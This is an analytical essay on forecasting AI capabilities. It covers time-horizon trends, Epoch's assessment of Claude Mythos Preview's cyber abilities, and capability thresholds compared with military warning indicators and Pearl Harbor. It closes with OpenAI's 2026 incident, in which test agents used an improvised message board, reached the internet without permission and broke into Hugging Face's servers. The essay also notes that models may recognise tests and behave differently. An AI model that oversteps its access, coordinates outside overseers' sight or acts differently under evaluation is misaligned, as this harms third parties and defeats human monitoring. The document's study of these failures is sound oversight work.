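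*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also finds, using a different method, that equal proportional increases in task length in METR's data do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty. For AI models, tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes barely differ in difficulty, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

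Lewis concedes that the case against the 2024 bend is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration measured with sharper tests would produce the same pattern. METR's later figures also suggest that the fast growth is more than an artefact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already beyond Fithian's flat stretch, had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Nine months later Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes by the same method, a doubling every 3.7 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR's most skilled people may have attempted its hardest tasks, in which case the doubling time could be wrong as well.

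A better reply is that overseers don't need equal units for many purposes. They mostly need to know when a model will be able to do a particular thing, and that date stays the same however the axis is labeled. Epoch tests its curves on results that were not used to fit them, which is a reasonable way to find out whether a trend helps with such forecasts. Lewis similarly advises arguing about specific matters, such as security incidents, insurance premiums and evaluation results, wherever possible.

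The scale still matters when a model beats all its predecessors, because "months ahead of trend" then depends on extending a line beyond the scores of earlier models. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30, and the next year's model scores 50. A straight line through the first three scores puts the new model one year early. Squaring every score leaves the order unchanged, but a line through the second and third scores now puts the new model 2.2 years early. Any claim that a record-breaking model is a certain number of months ahead should come with a wide margin of error. In 2026, people made several such claims about a single model.

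### Mythos Preview and the two versions of it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from the public because of what it called a large increase in capabilities. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair weaknesses in important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic claimed a leap in finding vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a program, and in developing exploits, which turn a known vulnerability into something an attacker can use.

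Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a specialised version of the ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed 16 days later and went on general release, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

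A month earlier, the essay *How good is Mythos?* had analyzed the public results then available and reached a very different conclusion. Its pooled estimate put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead of trend on cyber tests and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Even near the top of the estimate's uncertainty range, Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months ahead.

Epoch traced much of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, a copy saved before the model was complete, and that copy was indeed very close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Glasswing's participants received a much stronger version in April, so for a time some of the public evidence came from a weaker model than the one companies were already using. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the April version completed Cooling Tower, a difficult simulated attack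 that no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

METR also tested the early version, but its time horizon estimate was too imprecise to show whether the model was ahead of the trend. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days after Opus 4.5, it would have been about 14 hours on the day of the announcement. METR's interval is therefore consistent with a model anywhere from two months behind that trend to nearly six months ahead of it.

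Saturated tests also concealed the gap. The May essay cited a benchmark called CyberGym as its best evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Epoch suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, since unclear instructions and faulty problems keep even excellent models well below 100%. Two newer, less saturated benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a clear difference between the models. Lewis's objection applies here too, because adding difficult tests of exploit development raises the relative score of a model unusually good at it. This is a reason to give more weight to the range of three to 13 months than to the seven-month figure.

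Some of the evidence for a jump was also poor. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, about ten months ahead of trend. But OpenAI had already found that at least 16.4% of the problems were defective, so a model that solved the problems without knowing the answers should score little above 83.6%. The May essay suggests that the model may have memorised some of them. On SWE-bench Pro, which has different problems, Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend.

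Mythos Preview was apparently the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, finishing all the steps in three of ten attempts. The advance was modest, since its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had already reached step 28 in its best attempt.

### What it found, and who paid for the search

The evidence for a leap in finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for this skill, so it looked at the vulnerabilities that software makers reported. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded its 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May.

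Glasswing's participants were impressed with the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, used the model to find ways to improve some of its best-tested code.

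However, Glasswing gave organisations a new model and up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. With that much to spend, they will find more flaws even with older tools. The security startup AISLE reported that small models with public weights could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased.

The best natural experiment came from curl, a widely used data-transfer program and one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview became available. The new model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. One program is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if older models could already find most such flaws and few organisations had used them to look.

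Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but was unsure whether it was one in finding vulnerabilities. Epoch still thought the model was useful to defenders, because it saved them time by judging more accurately which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

### Back on the old line

Anthropic also tracks its models with its own index, which resembles Epoch's but uses different tests. Its frontier models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line, a level the trend would have reached roughly five months later. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration depended heavily on when it assumed the trend had changed. Progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change came with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it came with Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos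 announcement, scored just one point above the old line.

Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't cancel the earlier one, but it does make a lasting change of pace less likely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers two less dramatic explanations. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was far larger and took an unusual amount of computing power to train. A company can't increase its spending at that rate with every release. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Epoch's figures support this, since Opus 4.6 scored about two points below the trend for the whole field when it appeared in February. The May essay estimated that Mythos Preview was only one or two months ahead of the trend on Epoch's general index.

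### A few months early

Public reactions went well beyond any of these estimates. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". UK AISI's narrower finding was that the model was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. Because its simulated networks were undefended, the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

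On Epoch's central estimate, a model exactly on trend would have reached the same level of exploit development in November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. A software company that had read the trend correctly and planned to repair its older code by the autumn would have been unprepared in April.

Anthropic made up a little of the lost time by restricting access to Mythos Preview. By late July, UK AISI and CAISI had reached a very similar verdict about Kimi K3, whose weights were about to become public. K3 was weaker than the April version of Mythos Preview, but an attacker with a poorly defended target may not need the stronger model. However, GPT-5.5 had been generally available since April without causing a cyber catastrophe, which counts against the more alarming predictions.

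Forecasters can also be surprised when a trend has no clear break. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only weeks later, though with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, models had reached a working week, which was at the upper end of the range Cotra had thought likely. Cotra had noticed that recent growth might be faster than the long-run rate, but had allowed for only a little of the difference.

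A modest departure from trend can therefore cause a large surprise, and in exploit development it probably did. The flaws behind the surge in reported vulnerabilities, however, had been in the software for years, and the curl result suggests that earlier models could have found many of them. Software makers would have faced much of the same backlog with a model exactly on trend, once somebody paid for the search.

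## Warning indicators and capability thresholds

Intelligence services rarely learn directly of an enemy's decision to attack, so they watch for the preparations an attack requires. An army about to invade must at least supply its troops, alert or move them, and give them the order. Analysts work out and list these steps in advance, then judge from everything they see whether an attack is coming. AI developers do something similar when they decide which abilities would make a model dangerous and test new models for them.

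### How analysts build and read the lists

American agencies began compiling lists of indicators in about 1948. Grabo (2002) explained the method in *Anticipating Surprise*. She worked in American intelligence from 1942 to 1980 and specialised in warning from 1949.

A list of warning indicators combines what any country must do before it fights, what a particular country's military doctrine prescribes, and what that country did in its last real crisis. Analysts make the entries as specific as they can. For example, if a country's law allows it to recall reservists for only three months in peacetime, holding them longer could mean that it has passed a secret wartime decree.

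Some indicators prove much more than others. Grabo advised analysts to ask how often a development occurs when no war follows, and thought that methods such as Bayes' theorem could help them weigh each piece of evidence. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

odds of attack after a sign = odds before × P(sign if an attack is coming) / P(sign if not)

Suppose the chance of an attack is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and troops move towards the border before 90% of attacks but also in 30% of quiet periods. Seeing them move triples the odds, which raises the chance to 14%. If armies issue live ammunition before 60% of attacks but in only 2% of quiet periods, seeing that alone would raise the chance from 5% to 61%.

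Even a major crisis produces only a fraction of the indicators on a long warning list, and spies and satellites detect only some of those. Grabo therefore told warning analysts to treat what they could prove as the minimum that was happening. Specialists who tracked enemy units instead wanted proof of each one, and they took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65.

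Grabo wrote that ticking off items on an indicator list had never produced a warning and never would. She preferred a chronology of everything odd, including events on no list, ordered by when each thing happened. To judge the evidence as a whole, she asked whether a country's leaders were committed to a goal, whether force could achieve it, whether they had enough force, whether other means had run out, and whether the risk was tolerable. Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the answer to all five questions was yes.

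### How the lists mislead

Most preparations for war have an innocent explanation. In the summer of 1968, the Soviet Union described its mobilisation against Czechoslovakia as a series of exercises, and some Western observers believed it. A government can also encourage its enemy to think that real preparations are a bluff, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor. Grabo therefore gave more weight to expensive steps, because few governments call up half a million reservists just to make an impression. She also considered a few steps, such as full national mobilisation, hardly ambiguous.

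Repetition can make a large troop movement look normal. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how Egypt began holding yearly exercises near the Suez Canal in the late 1960s, partly to accustom Israel to seeing its troops there. In the formula above, each harmless exercise raises the probability of seeing the sign when no attack is coming, until the sign provides almost no evidence of one. About a week before the war of October 1973, Egypt called up reservists for what looked like another exercise, and two days before the attack it announced that it had released 20,000 of them.

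Indicator lists also tend to reflect the most recent crisis. American analysts learned from the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia a great deal about how the Soviet army mobilised, and they improved their lists with it. But precedent can also mislead. In the mid-1950s, one supervisor resisted for weeks the conclusion that Moscow was about to send arms to the Middle East, because it had never exported arms outside the communist world. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, some of the officials it had most surprised feared that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on its border.

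### The danger of waiting for certainty

Copple considers it a planning error to try to avoid these problems by waiting for a sign that nobody could mistake. At one meeting of American military planners, an officer suggested defining "unambiguous warning". After more than 90 minutes, the officers disagreed more than when they started.

Copple accepts that clear signs sometimes appear. In February 2022, Russia set up field hospitals near the Ukrainian border days before it invaded, yet France and Germany still did not believe an invasion was coming. Israel had planned to call up its reserves at least two days before any war, but in 1973 it issued only a partial call-up on the morning of the attack. A plan that starts only when the evidence is conclusive may start too late, so Copple wants military plans to rest on ambiguous warning, such as an enemy's posture and readiness.

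Ambiguous signs are common, and false alarms are costly. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, recalled that Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe. Warnings that had been correct when issued came to look false, and France and the Netherlands failed to alert their forces for the real attack in May 1940. Grabo also opposed assuming the worst every time, but she argued that some dangers justify action even when they are unlikely, and that a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the navy to disperse its fleet. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss, a 10% risk justifies it whenever it costs less than a tenth of that loss.

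### A biology threshold, step by step

A developer's safety policy turns the same reasoning into a procedure. The developer describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe (the threat model), states what level of ability would make this possible (the threshold), tests for that ability, and chooses safeguards according to the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is one of the most detailed examples.

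The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist. Its threat model is that many people might want such a weapon but lack the expertise to make it, and a model could supply that expertise. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

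Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because that would mean asking volunteers to build one. Instead, they use written questions about laboratory work, exercises in planning an experiment, and trials in which people carry out harmless procedures with a model's help. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, a capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons, partly because it could provide specific information that saved even experts a lot of time.

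The decision follows from a commitment that does not depend on what competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic must maintain at least its "ASL-3" protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. These protections include automatic filters on what users ask and receive, limits on access, and security measures. Since "probably" was enough for Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed, this part of the policy is close to what Copple recommends.

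### A trial with 153 novices

The most realistic public test of the ability behind CB-1 shows how hard that ability is to measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Half of the participants studied biological subjects and about a third studied other sciences or engineering, so the group was similar to the people CB-1 describes.

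For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a laboratory, working on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The others could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

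Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

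Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. This makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, at least for novices with four hours of training in using the models.

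The trial also left out much of the threat. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and nobody tested whether AI would help someone use a weapon. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Old weaknesses in new tests

The trial gives a good reason to distrust quicker tests of biological ability. Models were already outperforming experts on written questions about laboratory methods, but they gave novices little measurable help. A high score is therefore an ambiguous warning, since both a dangerous model and one that merely knows the textbook could achieve it. A model may also have seen the answers during training, or recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

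Saturation weakens the indicator further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by AI models under human direction, gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with around 90% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86%, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. Once every model passes a test, passing no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem falls to one.

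Harder and more realistic tests take longer, so their results can be out of date when they appear. Hong and colleagues published the results of their trial in February 2026, six months after it ended. Participants could use GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the trial. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the results, had a time horizon several times as long as GPT-5's on METR's software tasks. Software tasks are a poor guide to how much a model helps in a laboratory, but a result from the summer of 2025 can't establish what the models of 2026 can do.

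Developers try to allow for such delays by looking for a milder "precursor" ability that should appear before the dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the gap between the two may be too short, or that both abilities may arrive together. Suppose a developer tests every six months and the precursor appears four months before the dangerous ability. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, the developer will miss the warning one time in three. When a test catches it, an average of two months will remain before the dangerous ability appears.

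This problem remains if progress is smooth but accelerating. A developer's safety margin equal to a fourfold increase in time horizon would last 14 months if the horizon doubled every seven months, but the same margin would last only about six months at METR's estimated pace since 2024.

Unlike Israel's view of the Egyptian exercises, a written capability threshold doesn't shift just because people get used to more capable models. But the baseline for judging whether a model has crossed it can still drift. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI answers in ordinary search engines to give their control group an internet without AI. If evaluators instead compared each new model with whatever people already used, including the previous model, ten successive models could together make success about six times as likely without any single comparison looking alarming, because each model would make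 success only 1.2 times as likely.

### Threats that nobody listed

A developer can test only for dangers it has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider this a basic limit of evaluations. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human expert had considered. Evaluators can train a model on known software flaws to bring out hidden skill at exploiting them, but they have no examples of undiscovered kinds of flaw to train it on.

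Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons, but evaluators can't model a test for it closely on past cases. With such a broad category, they may know to watch for an unfamiliar danger without knowing what signs to look for. Grabo's chronology was partly a response to this difficulty, since analysts could record an odd event before they knew which threat it belonged to.

### When "no evidence" means very little

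Grabo told analysts to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence. A report that no troops had moved was useful only if it also listed which parts of the country were checked. Similarly, an AI evaluation that finds no dangerous ability is useful only if it also lists what was tested.

The novice trial shows how much this matters. Suppose an official had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks or had no effect. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting the doubling would miss it 64% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would correctly find no significant effect about 95% of the time. Learning only that the result was not significant should therefore lower the official's estimate of the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The exact figures slightly favoured the group without AI, which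 justifies lowering the estimate somewhat further, but they are far from ruling the effect out.

A model may also fail a test because of how evaluators used it. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum.

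Negative results can still be useful. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of a model. For instance, evaluators can use versions without safety training, which attackers usually can't. But that advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubted that evaluators in 2024 were thorough enough even with that advantage.

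### Should a threshold work as a tripwire?

Every indicator can mislead, so people disagree about how strictly it should trigger a response. Anthropic's original policy used what the company's February announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), calls "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds a threshold, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place. Agreeing on a rule in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result when a product is ready for release. It also lets outsiders check whether the developer complied, and gives governments and rival companies a shared threshold for action.

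Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as tripwires that set off fixed responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The review attributes this partly to the difficulty of choosing thresholds in advance, disagreement about what reaching them means, and the need to fit the response to circumstances. They want indicators to give people a shared vocabulary and a structure for ongoing judgment.

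This history can also support the opposite conclusion. If impressive results did not change policy, one reason may be that nobody had committed to acting on them. People who rely on judgment alone can get used to each new advance, as Israeli analysts got used to Egypt's exercises.

The two positions overlap because Sarma and colleagues also recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans. One of their examples is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. At the pace reported in November 2026, the best models would succeed at two-week tasks half the time by early 2027. Anyone who required greater reliability would put the date later, so people still have to decide whether a model has reached even a concrete trigger.

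An automatic response makes most sense when the danger is specific and a suitable safeguard already exists. Known biological weapons meet both conditions fairly well, and Anthropic has kept a firm minimum for them. For AI that greatly accelerates AI research, the company commits only to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. When nobody yet knows the right response, a trigger for a prompt review is more realistic than a trigger for a predetermined response.

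Even a firm commitment can change if its wording is revised. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold, explaining that the new text better matched the threat that concerned it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old version concerned help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources. To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although the new wording appears harder to meet. The company issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July. It publishes marked-up comparisons with most of them, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold has changed.

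## Scattered signals at Pearl Harbor and at OpenAI in 2026

Indicators help only when someone can see enough of them together to act. Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, American officials in Washington and Hawaii had many relevant pieces of information, but no single office had them all. OpenAI was in a similar position in the summer of 2026. Its staff noticed AI agents overstepping their limits in May, June and early July, and the agents then broke into another company's computers.

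### Who could read Japan's messages

By 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, which they code-named Magic. In 1946 the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, studied the congressional inquiry into the attack. Its report, *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor*, explains that the Army and Navy let very few people read the messages, because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned they were broken. Parker's *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (2013), a history for the National Security Agency, lists the recipients as the secretaries of state, war and the navy, the heads of the two services, a few senior officers and the president's naval aide. Two officers in naval intelligence chose which translations policymakers saw each day.

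The two commanders in Hawaii did not receive the messages. Admiral Husband Kimmel led the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short led the Army forces that were supposed to protect it. The Army considered its codes too weak to carry Magic to Short, and its intelligence chief assumed that the Navy would pass on anything important. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, and his chief planner both thought Kimmel was already getting Magic, and neither checked during more than six months of worsening relations with Japan.

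Secrecy also kept intelligence from some officials in Washington. In February 1941 Tokyo sent its embassy a detailed outline of the information its spies should collect, but nobody told the FBI, whose job was to catch them. The general in charge of one branch of Army intelligence was not allowed to read Magic, although one of his subordinates delivered it to others. The congressional committee concluded that officials had come to value keeping the codebreaking secret more than the information it produced. Because readers did not initial the messages, the committee could not establish who had seen which ones.

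### The request for ship positions

On November 15, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report on the ships in Pearl Harbor at irregular times but at least twice a week, and to take extra care to keep this secret. American translators finished the message on December 3. It and related messages of September 24 and November 20 stayed in Washington. The committee thought these messages showed a particular interest in the fleet's base and should have gone to Kimmel and Short. In another message, Tokyo asked for the first time about certain defences of the fleet in the harbour, but nobody translated it before the attack.

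These messages look more revealing now than they did then. Japanese diplomats were also collecting information about American ships and aircraft in Panama, Manila and several places on the West Coast. The committee did not think anyone could have read the Honolulu requests as a plan for bombing, and no senior officer in Washington gave them the importance they later acquired. After the war, Japanese officials described what the attackers had relied on and did not mention the consulate's plan of the ships' berths.

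### How Hawaii read the war warning

On November 27 the Chief of Naval Operations (1941) sent Kimmel a message that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning". It stated that talks with Japan had ended and that an aggressive move was likely within days. It ordered "an appropriate defensive deployment" and listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets for a landing, but did not mention Hawaii. According to *The War Warning of November 27th*, a digest of later testimony, the admiral who drafted the message said that it meant just what it said.

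Kimmel and Short could easily take this as news of a war about to begin thousands of miles away, and Japan did attack the Philippines. But they didn't need Magic to know that their own base was at risk. Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened* describes a January 1941 letter in which the Secretary of the Navy wrote that a war could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet or its base. He ranked air bombing as the greatest danger and torpedo planes as the second. Both commanders received copies. In March, General Martin and Admiral Bellinger, responsible for air defence in Hawaii, wrote a joint estimate that included an air attack without any warning from intelligence.

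After November 27, each commander assumed that the other was guarding against the danger. Short thought the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel thought the Army would have its radar, anti-aircraft guns and fighters on alert. Short had instead ordered precautions against sabotage. Kimmel did not make sure that Bellinger, who was responsible for the Navy's patrol planes, knew about the warning. One admiral took a task force out of the harbour without knowing about any of the warnings.

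The clearest sign came on December 3, when Washington told Kimmel that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes. Army and Navy experts overwhelmingly agreed afterwards that in those circumstances this meant war. Kimmel received such news four times in four days, but he did not consider it vitally important and did not pass it to Short. Short later testified that no other information would have affected him more. Some evidence suggests that Short's staff had heard it from the Navy and the FBI and told him, though the committee's minority considered this unproven.

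Kimmel's radio analysts had meanwhile lost track of four Japanese aircraft carriers. On December 1 the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs after only a month, instead of the usual six. Kimmel accepted an estimate that the carriers were probably near Japan. The radio station in the Philippines had also wrongly reported that they were still near Japan.

On December 6 the FBI gave both services the transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a Honolulu resident about aircraft flights, searchlights and ships. The Navy kept it for its linguists to study, and Kimmel did not see it until after the attack. An assistant intelligence officer took it to Short that evening, but Short and his intelligence chief saw no reason for excitement and suggested that the assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

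### The last morning

On the morning of December 7, officials in Washington read an intercept suggesting that Japan might take military action somewhere at one o'clock that afternoon, shortly after dawn in Hawaii. Stark hesitated to send it to the Pacific because he believed the outposts were already alert and did not want to confuse them. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, tried to warn the outposts as soon as he saw it. The Army's radio could not get through to Hawaii, the officer handling the message did not tell Marshall, and the warning arrived after the attack.

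About an hour before the first bombs fell, an American destroyer attacked a Japanese submarine near the harbour entrance. Its report went up the naval chain of command, where officers asked for confirmation, and Kimmel was still waiting for it when the Japanese planes arrived. Army radar had by then detected the planes more than 130 miles from Oahu. The radar operators called the Army's information centre, but the lieutenant on duty thought the planes were American bombers due from California and told them not to worry. Nobody connected the Navy's submarine report with the Army's radar sighting.

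The Army and Navy still did not share information promptly after the attack. The Army's radar crew plotted the planes' course back towards the north, where the carriers were, but Kimmel said he did not hear of this for two days. The Army also took a chart showing the carriers' position from a Japanese plane and did not show it to the Navy until the afternoon.

### Noise or poor organisation?

Roberta Wohlstetter argued that the signals became clear only once people knew what had happened. In a later essay that SKMurphy excerpts, she compared historians of the attack to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then finds the clues easy to spot. Memories of the confusion fade soonest, she wrote, which leaves the true signals looking "preternaturally clear". The Honolulu messages, for example, stand out today because everyone knows where the planes went, but at the time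 they were mixed in with similar messages about other harbours.

According to the Hoover Institution's summary of her book, she blamed not only noise but also earlier false alarms, barriers between departments and the wish to protect secret sources. So her critics mainly disagree with her about how much each cause mattered.

Parker thinks the main fault was the Navy's choice of which messages to decode. Between early September and December 4, American stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages and sent them to Washington, where there were too few people to read them promptly. About two thirds of the Navy's officer codebreakers worked there, mostly on diplomatic traffic and other duties, while 12 worked in Hawaii and nine in the Philippines. When codebreakers read surviving naval messages in 1945 and 1946, they found that the Japanese carriers had practised firing torpedoes at anchored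 battleships and had taken on extra fuel for a long voyage. Parker argues that the Navy might have avoided the disaster if it had concentrated on the Japanese naval code.

This is a strong criticism, but it benefits from hindsight. Parker prints 72 naval messages, about one in 370 of those the stations intercepted, and chose them knowing which fleet to look for and where it was going. An analyst in 1941 would have had to infer the target from the torpedo drills and the fuel. No one can know whether more codebreakers would have solved the code in time.

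The congressional committee gave more weight to organisation. It described the liaison between the Army and Navy in Hawaii as completely ineffective and recommended merging the two intelligence services. However, it only partly accepted some witnesses' argument that the system was to blame, reasoning that no system could make up for a lack of alertness and imagination. It held Kimmel and Short directly responsible for failing to meet the attack with the weapons they had. The *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Defense Department review, found instead that responsibility should be "broadly shared".

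The evidence supports different explanations for different signals. Noise explains well why nobody acted on the request for ship positions, but not why the destruction of the codes prompted so little action, since experts hardly disputed what it meant. Kimmel received that information but misjudged it, so it went no further. The failure to locate the carriers was mostly a problem of intelligence collection. On the last morning, the submarine report and the radar sighting would have been valuable together, but the Army and Navy had no working arrangement for combining them.

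Even with better organisation, the base might have been on alert without anyone forecasting the attack. Kimmel and Short maintained that Magic would have changed their whole view of the situation. The committee was unsure what they would have done with it, because they had misread the information they did have. Parker adds that the diplomatic messages showed Japan's hostility but not the movements of its fleets.

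### OpenAI's warnings, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, the test of skill at exploiting software flaws that Epoch AI had used in its analysis of Mythos Preview. An unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the sequence of alerts and decisions.

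| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the later response did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff judged that the run need not stop |
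| July 5–6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal software service | They took the service offline, patched it and told its maker about the flaw |
| July 7 | The repairs were in place | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
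| July 20 | Evidence from the two companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |

The intrusion peaked from July 11 to 13, two weeks after the June alert and less than a week after the tests resumed. By the end, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI realised only a week later that its own models were responsible, and announced this on July 21.

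OpenAI's staff learned about the message board twice, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. The team in May saw an agent using the board, and the responders in June identified it while investigating their alert. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response didn't know that the board existed or what communication between the agents might mean. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and let the tests restart.

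The July responders had reason to see the problem as an ordinary, repairable security flaw, and they did not yet understand its wider implications for controlling the models. A specialist in AI behaviour might have asked why agents that were supposed to work separately were cooperating, and whether they would look for another way to cooperate. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

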